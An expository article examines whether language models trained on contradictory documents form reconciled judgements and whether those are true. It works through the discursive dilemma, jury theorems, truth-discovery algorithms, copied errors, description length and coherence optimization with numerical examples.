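# What language models make of contradictory training documents: whether reconciling them yields new judgements, and whether those are true

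## Contradictory documents and the judgements a model might draw from them

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, called the corpus, and usually train it again to behave as an assistant. A base model is the network before this second round, when it has learned only to predict text.

The documents in a corpus contradict one another, even where their writers took care. Wikipedia is commonly used as training data, and in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) checked 700 random facts from the English edition against the rest of the encyclopedia. They confirmed that 23 of them (3.3%) contradicted another statement there, and they treat this as a lower bound because their search tool misses some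 contradictions. In one of their examples, François de Bourbon-Montpensier receives the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table elsewhere wrongly dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year of his birth.

A model that trains on both pages might keep giving some probability to each date, or it might settle on one. With more complicated disagreements, it might reach a conclusion that neither side wrote. A reconciled judgement is one that a model reaches by combining conflicting documents, and it need not appear in any of them. Whether training produces such judgements, and whether they are true, depends first on what the model is trained to do.

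### What a base model learns to do

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, averaged over the text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, a token given one eighth has a loss of three bits, and a token given a probability near one has a loss near zero.

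These are the same bits used to measure file size. An outcome of probability p takes roughly log(1/p) bits to write down (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*), so good forecasts produce short files. The standard way to turn forecasts into a file is arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes step by step. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the actual first token's slice, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the document. A binary number that picks out the last slice then identifies the whole document. If the model predicted the document well, the last slice is wide and the number needs only a few digits.

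Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) show in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the code for a document is at most two bits longer than the model's total loss on it. Conversely, they prove that any efficient code that preserves the alphabetical order of documents can be turned into a predictor whose average loss is no greater than the code's average length. So a lower loss does mean a shorter code for the text, and the two are nearly equal.

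Nobody can decode the file without the model, so strictly the bits for the parameters count as well, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges. They can make up most of the total. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the parameters included the total was about 14 times the original. The description length of some data is this full total, the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits for the data given that rule. The training loss measures only the part for the data.

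Suppose that half the documents about the dukedom give 1515 and half give 1492, and that nothing in the preceding words shows which date is coming. A model that gives each date a probability of one half has a loss of one bit every time. A model that puts 90% on the correct date has a loss of 0.15 bits when the document is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, which averages 1.74. Favouring the correct date therefore makes the model a worse predictor. Its average loss would be lower with frequency matching, which means giving each answer the probability with which it occurred in training. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses frequency matching as a baseline. In the paper's main corpora, each mathematics problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a frequency matcher gives the correct solution a probability of exactly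 one half, and a model that prefers correct answers must give it more than that.

How often people write a sentence is a different quantity from how likely it is to be true, and *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) gives the two separate symbols. The training loss depends directly only on how often people write the sentence.

A document's earlier words may carry a clue to who wrote it or whether it is reliable, and a model that picks this up will predict better. For example, an article that has already got three dates wrong may get the fourth wrong too. Hidden quantities like these, which a model infers because they help prediction, are called latent variables. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network trained on an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another,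 and some believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. The network learned to write as one author at a time. Of the new articles it wrote, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the type that believes everything.

A linear probe could also identify the type of author from the network's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property in a model's activations. The encyclopedia was an artificial toy example, and the paper acknowledges that it is a poor stand-in for natural text.

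### Three authors and a conclusion that none of them holds

When documents disagree about a single date, a model can at most pick the right one. Disagreements over connected claims leave more room for new judgements. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise so that their company can buy a guard against electrocution. The employees could equally be three authors who have each written a document on the question. All three accept that the workers should give up the rise if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each author doubts a different one of these premises.

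| | The danger is serious | The guard would work | The loss is bearable | The workers should give up the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Author 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Author 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each member here is logically consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts every premise by two votes to one and unanimously rejects what follows from them. Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* calls this the discursive dilemma and presents it as the general form of a puzzle about courts. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most that the defendant broke it, while only one judge in three finds both and so holds the defendant liable. A group therefore sometimes cannot both follow its members' votes on each claim and hold a consistent view overall. List and Pettit prove that this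 problem affects every procedure that meets a few undemanding conditions, not just majority voting.

To tell whether the workers should give up the rise, we need to know how reliable the authors are, because logic alone is not enough. *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2012) uses a simple model in which every author has the same chance of judging a premise correctly, whether it is true or false, and the authors err independently. We assume that this chance is 80% and that each premise has a prior probability of 50%, independently of the others.

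An author who affirms a premise multiplies the odds in its favour by four, since 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4, and an author who denies it divides them by four. Two affirmations and one denial leave odds of four to one. Each premise is therefore 80% likely to be true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, and this is also the probability of the conclusion. The complete view of Author 1, on which the guard would fail but the other two premises hold, has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%, and the same goes for the other two authors. (The remaining 10.4% covers the cases in which more than one premise is false.)

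So the conclusion that nobody asserts is four times as likely as any view that somebody holds. Each author derived their denial from a doubt about one premise, which the other two accept, so the three denials are not separate pieces of evidence about the pay rise. Together, the documents quadruple the conclusion's probability from its initial 12.5% (one half cubed), although all three reject it.

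Still, at 51.2%, the new judgement is only slightly more likely to be true than false, and that depends on assuming the authors are right 80% of the time. If they are right less than about 79.4% of the time, the judgement is more likely to be false. At 70%, its probability is 34.3%. Even at 70%, the combination of three true premises remains the most likely complete view, since each author's own view has a probability of 14.7%.

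The best way to combine the documents therefore depends on what one wants from them. Hartmann and Sprenger prove that if the authors do better than chance, taking the majority view on each premise and deriving the conclusion is the most likely way to get both the premises and the conclusion right, among procedures that don't favour one answer. Rabinowicz and Bovens, in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, find that a direct vote on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if only the final answer matters, whether or not the reasons for it are right. If the authors are right 70% of the time and their votes fall as in the table, the direct vote is more reliable, and its unanimous "no" is probably correct.

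### What a model could do with these documents

Suppose a corpus contains these three documents, or thousands like them. A base model could imitate each author separately, continuing a text by Author 1 as Author 1 would, including the doubts about the guard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly describes pre-training as producing a predictive model that can simulate a wide range of personas from its data. Such a model has no opinion of its own about the pay rise, and none of the authors it imitates supports giving it up, so that conclusion never comes up, even though it is 51.2% likely to be true.

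The model could also adopt the majority view on each claim separately. The vote ratio of a claim is the share of documents or authors that assert it rather than deny it, here two thirds for each premise and zero for the conclusion. A model whose confidence in each sentence followed the vote ratio would reproduce the bottom row of the table, including its contradiction. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, use this to explain part of the inconsistency in what language models write.

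The remaining possibility is to revise the whole until it fits together. Betz and Richardson model this on the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium, a process of small local corrections that each improve the fit among a few beliefs. The goal is coherence, which a set of judgements has to the extent that it is free of contradiction and each judgement is predictable from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes several stricter and looser versions. A. C. Ewing wanted every belief in the set to follow logically from the rest, while C. I. Lewis wanted the rest only to make it more probable.

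However, the majority's inconsistent row can be repaired either by accepting the conclusion or by keeping the "no" and giving up a premise. Accepting the conclusion gives a view that is 51.2% likely to be entirely true, while giving up a premise gives one author's complete view, which is 12.8% likely to be. A reviser who wanted to overrule as few votes as possible would make the worse choice, because giving up a premise overrules four of the twelve votes in the table and accepting the conclusion overrules six. Ewing's standard happens to favour the better choice. If all three premises and the conclusion are true, each of the four follows from the other three, and no other consistent row has that property. But the standard would favour the same row if the authors were right only 70% of the time, when the conclusion is probably false, because how well the claims fit together does not depend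 on how reliable the authors are. Critics of coherence theories have long made the related argument that for any coherent system there could be another that is just as coherent and incompatible with it.

### Judgements that no document contains

A judgement may be absent from every document in at least three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A judgement that a model draws from its training documents may be an unstated conclusion, one that follows from what a document says but doesn't appear in it. Betz and Richardson included such conclusions in some of their artificial corpora. Their simulated authors rank a set of items, which one can picture as tennis players in order of height, and some authors may compare only players who are close together in their ranking. Such an author writes down less than half of what they believe, but the rest follows from what they write.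 A model that fills in a missing comparison between a very tall player and a very short one produces a sentence that is new to the corpus but states something the author already believed.

A model may arrive at a combination of claims that nobody held. The three premises about the guard are an example. Two documents assert each premise, no document asserts all three, and together they imply a claim that every author rejects. To combine them, a model has to take some parts of different documents and leave out others.

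A new judgement may also be an answer that is more reliable than any single source. The sentence itself can be familiar, but no document says how much to trust it. If three independent authors are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. That figure is an average over unanimous and split votes. When the authors split two to one, as they do on every premise about the guard, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The model has then gained a new combination of premises, but it is no surer of any premise than a single author would have made it.

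There are three main views of what happens when a model is trained on contradictory documents. The first is that reconciling them recovers the truth, because accurate documents agree with one another while mistaken ones err in different ways. The second is that the model learns whichever consistent account of its documents is shortest to state, whether or not it is true, because a lower loss means a shorter code. The third is that a model trained only to predict text keeps the contradictions unless a further step removes them.

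## The view that reconciliation recovers the truth because errors differ

Accurate documents about the same event agree with one another, but inaccurate ones can be wrong in many different ways. A writer who gets the date of a dukedom wrong could put it in any of dozens of years, and two writers who make their mistakes separately will rarely choose the same year. If errors behave like that, agreement between independent sources is good evidence that they are right. A model that settled contradictions in favour of the answer with the most independent support would usually settle them correctly. It would not need to be told which documents are accurate, because the pattern of agreement is already in the text.

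### Voting among independent sources

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

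If eleven independent sources are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 such sources the figure is about 98%. But if each source is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, and adding more sources lowers that further. Copying also removes the benefit of a majority. If ten of the eleven sources copied the other one, and that one is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

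Yes-or-no questions are the least favourable case for this view, because all sources that are wrong give the same answer. Questions about dates, names and quantities have more possible wrong answers. Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε and its errors are spread evenly over n false answers, so that any particular false answer has probability ε/n. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, proves that the answer with the most votes is then the most likely to be true as long as 1 − ε > ε/n. When there is only one false answer, this is Condorcet's requirement that sources be right more than half the time, but with 20 false answers the condition holds even for sources that are wrong 95% of the time.

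Suppose 100 articles independently date the dukedom. Only 20 give the correct year, 1515, and the other 80 are spread evenly over 20 wrong years. Each wrong year appears in only four articles, so 1515 is by far the most common date even though 80 articles are wrong. But if 30 of those 80 had copied 1492 from the same faulty table, 1492 would be the most common date instead.

A language model could produce the result of this kind of vote without any special mechanism. If a base model gives each answer a probability that matches its frequency in the training data, its most probable answer is the most common one in that data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use this to explain chess models that outplay the people whose games they learned from.

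Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this idea on invented facts. Each of their 100 simulated experts knew a random fifth of the facts and had a wrong name in each of the others. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text by all 100. Its most probable answer was correct more than 80% of the time, compared with 20% for each expert. When they sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, accuracy stayed close to the experts' level. So the model's predictions still contained the errors at about their original frequency, and only taking the top answer removed most of them.

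The experts' errors in this experiment were independent and random by design. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote isn't always reliable.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

A plain vote gives careful and careless sources the same weight. If one knew how reliable each source was, one could weight its votes accordingly and work out the most probable answers, but measuring that reliability seems to require an answer key.

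Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both the true responses and the observers' reliability from medical records, where several observers may record a patient's response differently and nobody knows the true one. Their method starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. In the simple form given in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021), the first step finds the most probable answers given the current reliabilities, and the second finds the most probable reliabilities given those answers. In the full model, a source's reliability is a table of how often it gives each answer for each true answer. For yes-or-no claims, a single number per source is often enough.

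The following table shows what five authors say about seven claims.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Author B | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Author C | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Author D | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Author E | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

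We start by treating the majority's answers as correct. Authors A and B agree with them on six claims out of seven, and the other three authors agree on five. Because seven claims is a small sample, we add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer for each author, which keeps the estimates away from 0% and 100%. This gives A and B an estimated reliability of 7/9, or 78%, and C, D and E 6/9, or 67%.

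Now we count the votes again with these weights. An author who is right 78% of the time multiplies the odds of an answer by 3.5, and one who is right 67% of the time doubles them. On claim 7, the two votes for "yes" multiply its odds by 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, while the three votes for "no" multiply its odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. "Yes" is now more probable, at about 1.5 to 1, although most of the authors reject it.

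With this new verdict, A and B agree with the estimated answers on all seven claims, while C, D and E each agree on only four. The estimated reliabilities become 89% for A and B and 56% for the others, and the odds for "yes" on claim 7 rise to about 33 to 1. Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. It has overruled the majority on claim 7 without an answer key, because C, D and E each went against everyone else on two of the earlier claims.

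When the sources are websites, researchers call this task truth discovery. TruthFinder, an early program of this kind, also counts a vote for one value as partial support for similar values. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied the approach to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. By default, every source starts with an accuracy of 80%. The program computes the probability that each fact is true from the accuracy of the sources that give it, resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeats. It also estimates how often the extraction software misread a page, because these misreadings were far more common than errors on the pages.

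The authors checked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a site is in the web's network of links. Conversely, 14 of 15 well-known gossip sites were in the top 15% on PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. So the pattern of agreement carries information about reliability that popularity does not. An answer key still helped a lot. When the program took its starting accuracies from Freebase, a large public database of facts, its average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. (The test answers came largely from Freebase too, so the gain may be somewhat flattering.)

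All these programs keep an explicit score for every source. Training a language model includes no such step, so the programs are only an analogy for what a network may do. They show that a corpus can contain enough information to work out which sources are reliable, but they do not show that a language model learns which sources to trust.

### Copied errors

Authors A and B give identical answers to all seven claims. Perhaps both are careful, or perhaps B copied A. If B copied A, B's answers add no evidence and we should leave them out. The "yes" on claim 7 is then worth 3.5 against 8, and the verdict goes back to "no". The verdict therefore depends on whether B copied A, which the table does not record. The Dawid–Skene model excludes copying. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) gives the model's key assumption as the independence of the sources' responses given the true answer.

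One can sometimes detect copying from the answers alone, because two good sources will agree on many true values without copying but should rarely make the same mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava calculate how strongly each kind of agreement suggests copying. In their main settings for real data, a source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 false values to choose from, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability 0.2² / 100, or 0.0004, while a source and its copier do so with probability 0.16. Each shared false value therefore makes copying about 400 times more likely relative to independence. Each shared true value makes it only 1.2 times more likely, and each disagreement makes it five times less likely. On yes-or-no claims, which have only one false answer, a shared error makes copying only about four times more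 likely, so copying is much harder to detect.

The calculation requires the true values, but estimating those requires knowing who copied whom, so the program alternates between the two as before. In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about everyone, while sources 4 and 5 copied source 3 and added some errors. A plain vote gets three researchers wrong because it counts the copies. Without the two copiers, the vote is right about four of the five. The remaining three sources give different answers for the last researcher, and the program chooses source 1's answer because source 1 now has the best record.

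Weighting sources by their record while ignoring copying can do harm. In the same example, sources 3 and 4 would seem the most accurate because they agree with a majority made up largely of copies, and the extra weight would reinforce their errors. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, the methods that weighted sources this way did worse than plain voting.

The program was also tested on data from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. The results were checked against the covers of 100 books. Plain voting gave the right list of authors for 71% of them. Weighting by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, discounting copies alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A version of TruthFinder that treated similar values as unrelated also got 71%. It rated the bookstores 91% accurate on average, when the true figure was about 54%.

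Detection works less well against sources that hide their copying. In another simulation, 1,000 sources that simply repeated one another could not make a false value win against 25 ordinary sources. But six sources could do so when they copied only half of their other answers and filled in the rest at random, because they then looked independent.

### Swapping true and false

Even with perfectly independent sources, a second set of estimates for the seven claims fits just as well. It reverses all seven verdicts and the reliabilities, so that A and B are right 11% of the time instead of 89%, and the others 44% instead of 56%.

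Under the original estimates, claim 1 is true and A says "yes" with probability 89%. Under the reversed estimates, claim 1 is false and A is wrong 89% of the time, so A still says "yes" with probability 89%. Every other cell in the table also has the same probability under both sets of estimates, so if true and false claims were equally likely to begin with, the whole table does too. Adding more authors or claims would not show which set is right, since each new cell would also have the same probability under both.

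Breaking the tie takes an assumption from outside the data. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists the usual ones, which are that every source is right at least half the time, that the sources' average accuracy is at least one half, or that one particular source is right at least half the time. Very little outside information is needed, since a single source known to beat chance would be enough. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining many unreliable labelling rules, assumes that average accuracy is above one half. Under that assumption, its upper limit on the error of the combined vote shrinks exponentially as the number of sources grows. A program that starts every source at 80% accuracy makes a similar assumption.

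The swap is less of a problem when there are many ways to be wrong. Sources whose errors are spread over 20 different years cannot all be right, so the reversed account no longer fits. But the problem returns if the false documents all follow one consistent rule or story. Each question then has two main answers again, and someone who sees only which documents agree cannot tell which set of answers is true.

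### How far websites meet the conditions

The view depends on sources being independent, being right more often than chance, and making different errors. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) examined 2011 data from 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites. They checked the flight data against the airlines' own websites and the stock data against a vote among five popular finance sites. The stock check probably overstates the accuracy of voting slightly. The sites gave conflicting values for 70% of the items. The most common value was right 90.8% of the time for stocks and 86.4% for flights.

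Most of the sites were better than chance. Their average accuracy was 86% for stocks and 80% for flights, though flight sites ranged from 43% to 99%, and one stock site that had stopped updating was right only 6% of the time. Google's estimates for the wider web are similar, with 52% of websites scoring above 0.8. However, these scores are weaker evidence because they cluster around 0.8, the program's default starting value.

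The assumption that sources make errors independently held less well. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight sites that shared data, and the data from one group of four sites were right only 53% of the time. Keeping one site from each group raised the accuracy of the most common value from 86.4% to 92.7% for flights and from 90.8% to 92.3% for stocks. The flight sites disagreed less than the stock sites, but their most common value was wrong more often, mainly because sites had copied wrong values from one another. Flight values given by 50% to 60% of the sites were right only half the time.

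Only some of the errors differed from site to site. The researchers examined 25 stock items and 25 flight items to see why the sites disagreed. For stocks, 46% of the disagreements came from ambiguous definitions, such as whether a dividend covers a quarter or a year, and 34% came from out-of-date figures. Such errors repeat, because every site that uses the same unusual definition will be wrong in the same way. Outright mistakes seemed to explain 11% of the disagreements for stocks and 56% for flights. Across the two data sets, more than 10% of the correct values were not the most common answer.

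Stock prices and departure times are probably a favourable case, since each has a definite answer that many sites can look up. News stories and popular beliefs spread from one writer to the next. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the example of an obituary of Steve Jobs that appeared while he was alive. When many sites repeat such a story, they share one error instead of making different errors independently.

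Sources can also make the same mistake without copying, if they rely on the same evidence or learned from the same textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can restore independence by considering only cases in which the shared evidence is the same, but that in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and most people get the answer wrong. Suppose the shared evidence is good for 80% of questions, where each source is right 70% of the time, and misleading for the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. A single source is right 62% of the time overall. As the number of sources grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 80% but no further, because adding sources makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

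## The view that reconciliation finds the shortest consistent account, true or not

On this view, a model that reconciles its documents ends up with whichever account takes the fewest bits to encode, even if that account is false. When the false documents all follow one consistent rule, they agree with one another as closely as the true ones do, and a false rule can be just as simple as a true one.

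### The cost of an account in bits

The argument comes from the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between explanations of some data. In the simplest form, which Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets out, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H).

The description length is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H), which equals −log P(D|H), is the length of the data given the hypothesis. A one-line program can print 10,000 bits that repeat 0001, but the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the results themselves.

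Suppose some documents answer 1,000 mathematics problems correctly, and all the answers follow from a rule that takes 100 bits to state. Once we have the rule, the answers need no further bits. Now suppose other documents get the same problems wrong, and each wrong answer is a random choice among ten values. No rule predicts these answers, so each one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and the whole set takes 3,322. A learner that had to pick the shorter of the two accounts would pick the correct one, which is more than 3,200 bits shorter.

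Wrong answers can follow a rule too. In one of Krestnikov's corpora, the writer always expands a(b + c) as ab + c, when the correct expansion is ab + ac. Such answers are a coherent falsehood, a set of false claims that all follow one rule or story. If the false rule also takes 100 bits, the two accounts tie, and if it takes 90, the method selects the false one. Neither term in the sum depends on whether the account is true. Grünwald lists among the method's advantages that it makes sense whether or not any of the hypotheses is true.

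The 100-bit figure also depends on the language used to state the rule. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, however long the data are. That constant hardly matters for a very long sequence, but it could easily decide which of two rules of about 100 bits is shorter. A false rule might also be short for a model just because it resembles something the model has already learned.

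A network's rules aren't written down anywhere, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to estimate their length in bits from the training run. Bob has a set of problems, and Alice wants to send him the answers. Both start with the same untrained network. Alice encodes the first batch of answers using the network's predictions, Bob decodes them, and both train their copies on that batch before going on to the next. By the end, Bob has the answers and the trained network, although Alice never sent him any parameters. In our example, a rule adds bits to Alice's messages only until the network has learned it, while the random errors keep adding 3.32 bits each.

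Alice will have used more bits than the trained network's loss on the answers. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, Yang and colleagues prove that this excess is, on average, an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters. In tests on two standard sets of labelled images, the excess had a correlation of at least 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on the training images. So a short description goes with good predictions on new data from the same source. But if the people who labelled the images had all applied the same false rule, the network would be good at predicting false labels.

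### When the corpus contains both accounts

So far the learner has had to choose one account, but a base model doesn't have to, because it trains on the true and false documents together and its loss is computed on both. Krestnikov calculates the bits needed to encode such a corpus by adding the bits for both accounts, the bits that record which account each document follows, and the bits still needed to encode the answers after that.

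Suppose each of the 1,000 problems appears in two documents, one right and one wrong, in an unpredictable order. Recording which is wrong takes one bit per problem.

| False documents | True rule | False answers | Which document is which | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 100 | 3,322 | 1,000 | 4,422 |
| One false rule | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| One false rule, and the wording shows who follows it | 100 | 100 | close to 0 | about 200 |

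The shortest description of the corpus with one false rule contains both rules. Without the false rule, its 1,000 answers have to be listed separately, which takes 3,322 bits instead of the 100 needed for the rule. Leaving out the true rule adds just as many bits. If nothing in a document shows which rule it follows, a model that has learned both gives each answer a probability of one half, which is frequency matching. Compression alone therefore doesn't favour either account. If the wording does show which rule a document follows, there is even less reason for the model to favour one, since it can predict both kinds of document almost perfectly.

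With random errors, the same model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of the ten wrong values. The correct answer ranks first only because the errors are split among those values, as in a plain vote.

A small model may have room for only one account, but limited room does not favour the true account over a false one. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that pre-training discards whatever does not serve the training objective. A model short of room should stop memorising the random errors, since each one takes as many bits to store as it saves. But a false rule that takes 100 bits to store and saves over 3,000 saves exactly as much space as the true rule.

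This reasoning describes an ideal learner, which training a network only approximates. Krestnikov expected false rules to lose more probability as they got longer, but the training experiments did not support this.

### Choosing one answer to every question

To reach a verdict, the model needs a further step that makes it commit to a single set of answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study such a step in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* and give the best formal case that it leads towards the truth. They want to explain how language models can become more accurate without any feedback, for instance when copies of a model debate each other.

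They define the coherence of a complete set of answers, one for each question, as the log probability of the first answer plus the log probability of each later answer given those before it. This sum is the log of the joint probability of all the answers. With arithmetic coding, the same number with its sign reversed is the length in bits of the code for the whole set. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description, given the model's probabilities.

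The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most popular answer to each question. In an example from the paper, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% split evenly over four combinations of other sauces, with 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others. But 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, so both are more popular than mayonnaise on those foods.

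We can apply the same measure to the three authors who disagree about the pay rise. If each author is right 80% of the time, the view that accepts all three premises and the conclusion has a coherence of log₂ 0.512 = −0.97, while each author's own view has −2.97. The inconsistent majority row has a probability of zero, so its coherence is minus infinity. Maximising coherence therefore selects the reconciled view, which no author holds. But these calculations use the probability that each view is true. A model that had learned only what the three authors write would assign a probability of one third to each author's view and almost zero to the reconciled view, so maximising coherence would select one author's view.

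### The guarantee and its condition

Qiu and colleagues first consider a setting in which someone has supplied the correct answers to N of the questions. They score a complete set of answers by its accuracy on those N questions minus a penalty for length, which statisticians call a regularizer:

penalty = √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

L is the description length of the set of answers, −log₂ P, where P is the set's probability under a chosen model, the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of every possible set on all the questions is within this penalty of its accuracy on the N labelled ones.

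With 1,000 labels and δ = 5%, the penalty is 0.32 for a set of answers that takes 100 bits and 1.82 for one that takes 3,322 bits. An arbitrary list of answers, which takes 3,322 bits, therefore scores below zero even if it matches every label. The true rule takes 100 bits and scores 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. A false rule of the same length has the same penalty, so it scores lower only because it gets the labelled questions wrong.

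Theorem 5.5 of the paper concerns the choice of prior. Let D be the distribution that generates the correct answers. In the simplest case, the guarantee is

accuracy ≥ A − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))) × (H(D) + KL(D‖P)).

A is the average accuracy of answers drawn from D itself, and H(D) is the entropy of D, a measure of how much those answers vary. KL(D‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode answers from D with a code designed for the prior. The closer the prior is to D, the better the guarantee. (The published theorem has H(D) with the opposite sign, but the proof gives the version above, and the best prior is the same either way.)

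The theorem holds only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length of the answers, which makes the guarantee weak. For example, if D always gives the same true answers, the prior needs 100 bits to describe them, and log₂(1/δ) is 1,000, then with 1,000 labels the first deduction alone is 1.41 and the theorem guarantees nothing. With 200,000 labels, the deductions are 0.10 and 0.01, so the guaranteed accuracy is 89%. A prior that needed only 50 bits would raise the guarantee by half a percentage point. Qiu and colleagues warn that maximising a lower bound is a weaker result than being the best method in practice, and that they have not compared their method with other regularizers.

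The larger problem is what D stands for. Accuracy in the theorem means agreement with answers drawn from D. Qiu and colleagues recommend a pretrained language model as the prior because it has trained on the largest available sample of D, but that sample is human text. If D is the distribution of what people write, the theorem is about predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If D is the distribution of correct answers, nobody has trained a model on a sample of it, and the recommendation depends on how closely human writing resembles correct answers.

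For arithmetic or the capitals of countries, the resemblance is probably close, but it can fail badly where a minority holds a consistent false view. Suppose careful authors write 70% of the documents on 20 yes-or-no questions and get each answer right 90% of the time, independently. Members of a movement write the other 30% and all give the same 20 wrong answers. On any single question, the correct answer has a probability of 63%, so a model that took the most probable answer each time would get all 20 right. But the complete list of correct answers has a probability of only 0.7 × 0.9²⁰ = 8.5%, while the movement's list has 30%, so the most coherent set of answers is wrong on every question. The careful authors' differing mistakes help the truth when each question is decided separately, but hurt it here because they spread probability over many different lists.

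Qiu and colleagues accept that the prior must be truthful to some degree. They require the true set of answers to have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the prior. The example meets this condition, since the true list takes 3.6 bits and the average draw takes about 7.4. But the condition doesn't ensure that the true set is the most coherent one, which has the shortest description of all.

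A few labelled questions would expose the movement, because the answers on its list would be wrong. But the methods that Qiu and colleagues set out to explain usually maximise coherence without any labels. They suggest that this has the same effect as using labels, because the pretrained model already encodes what it learned from its training data. They offer this as a conjecture with a heuristic argument, and it again depends on the correct answers coming from the training data.

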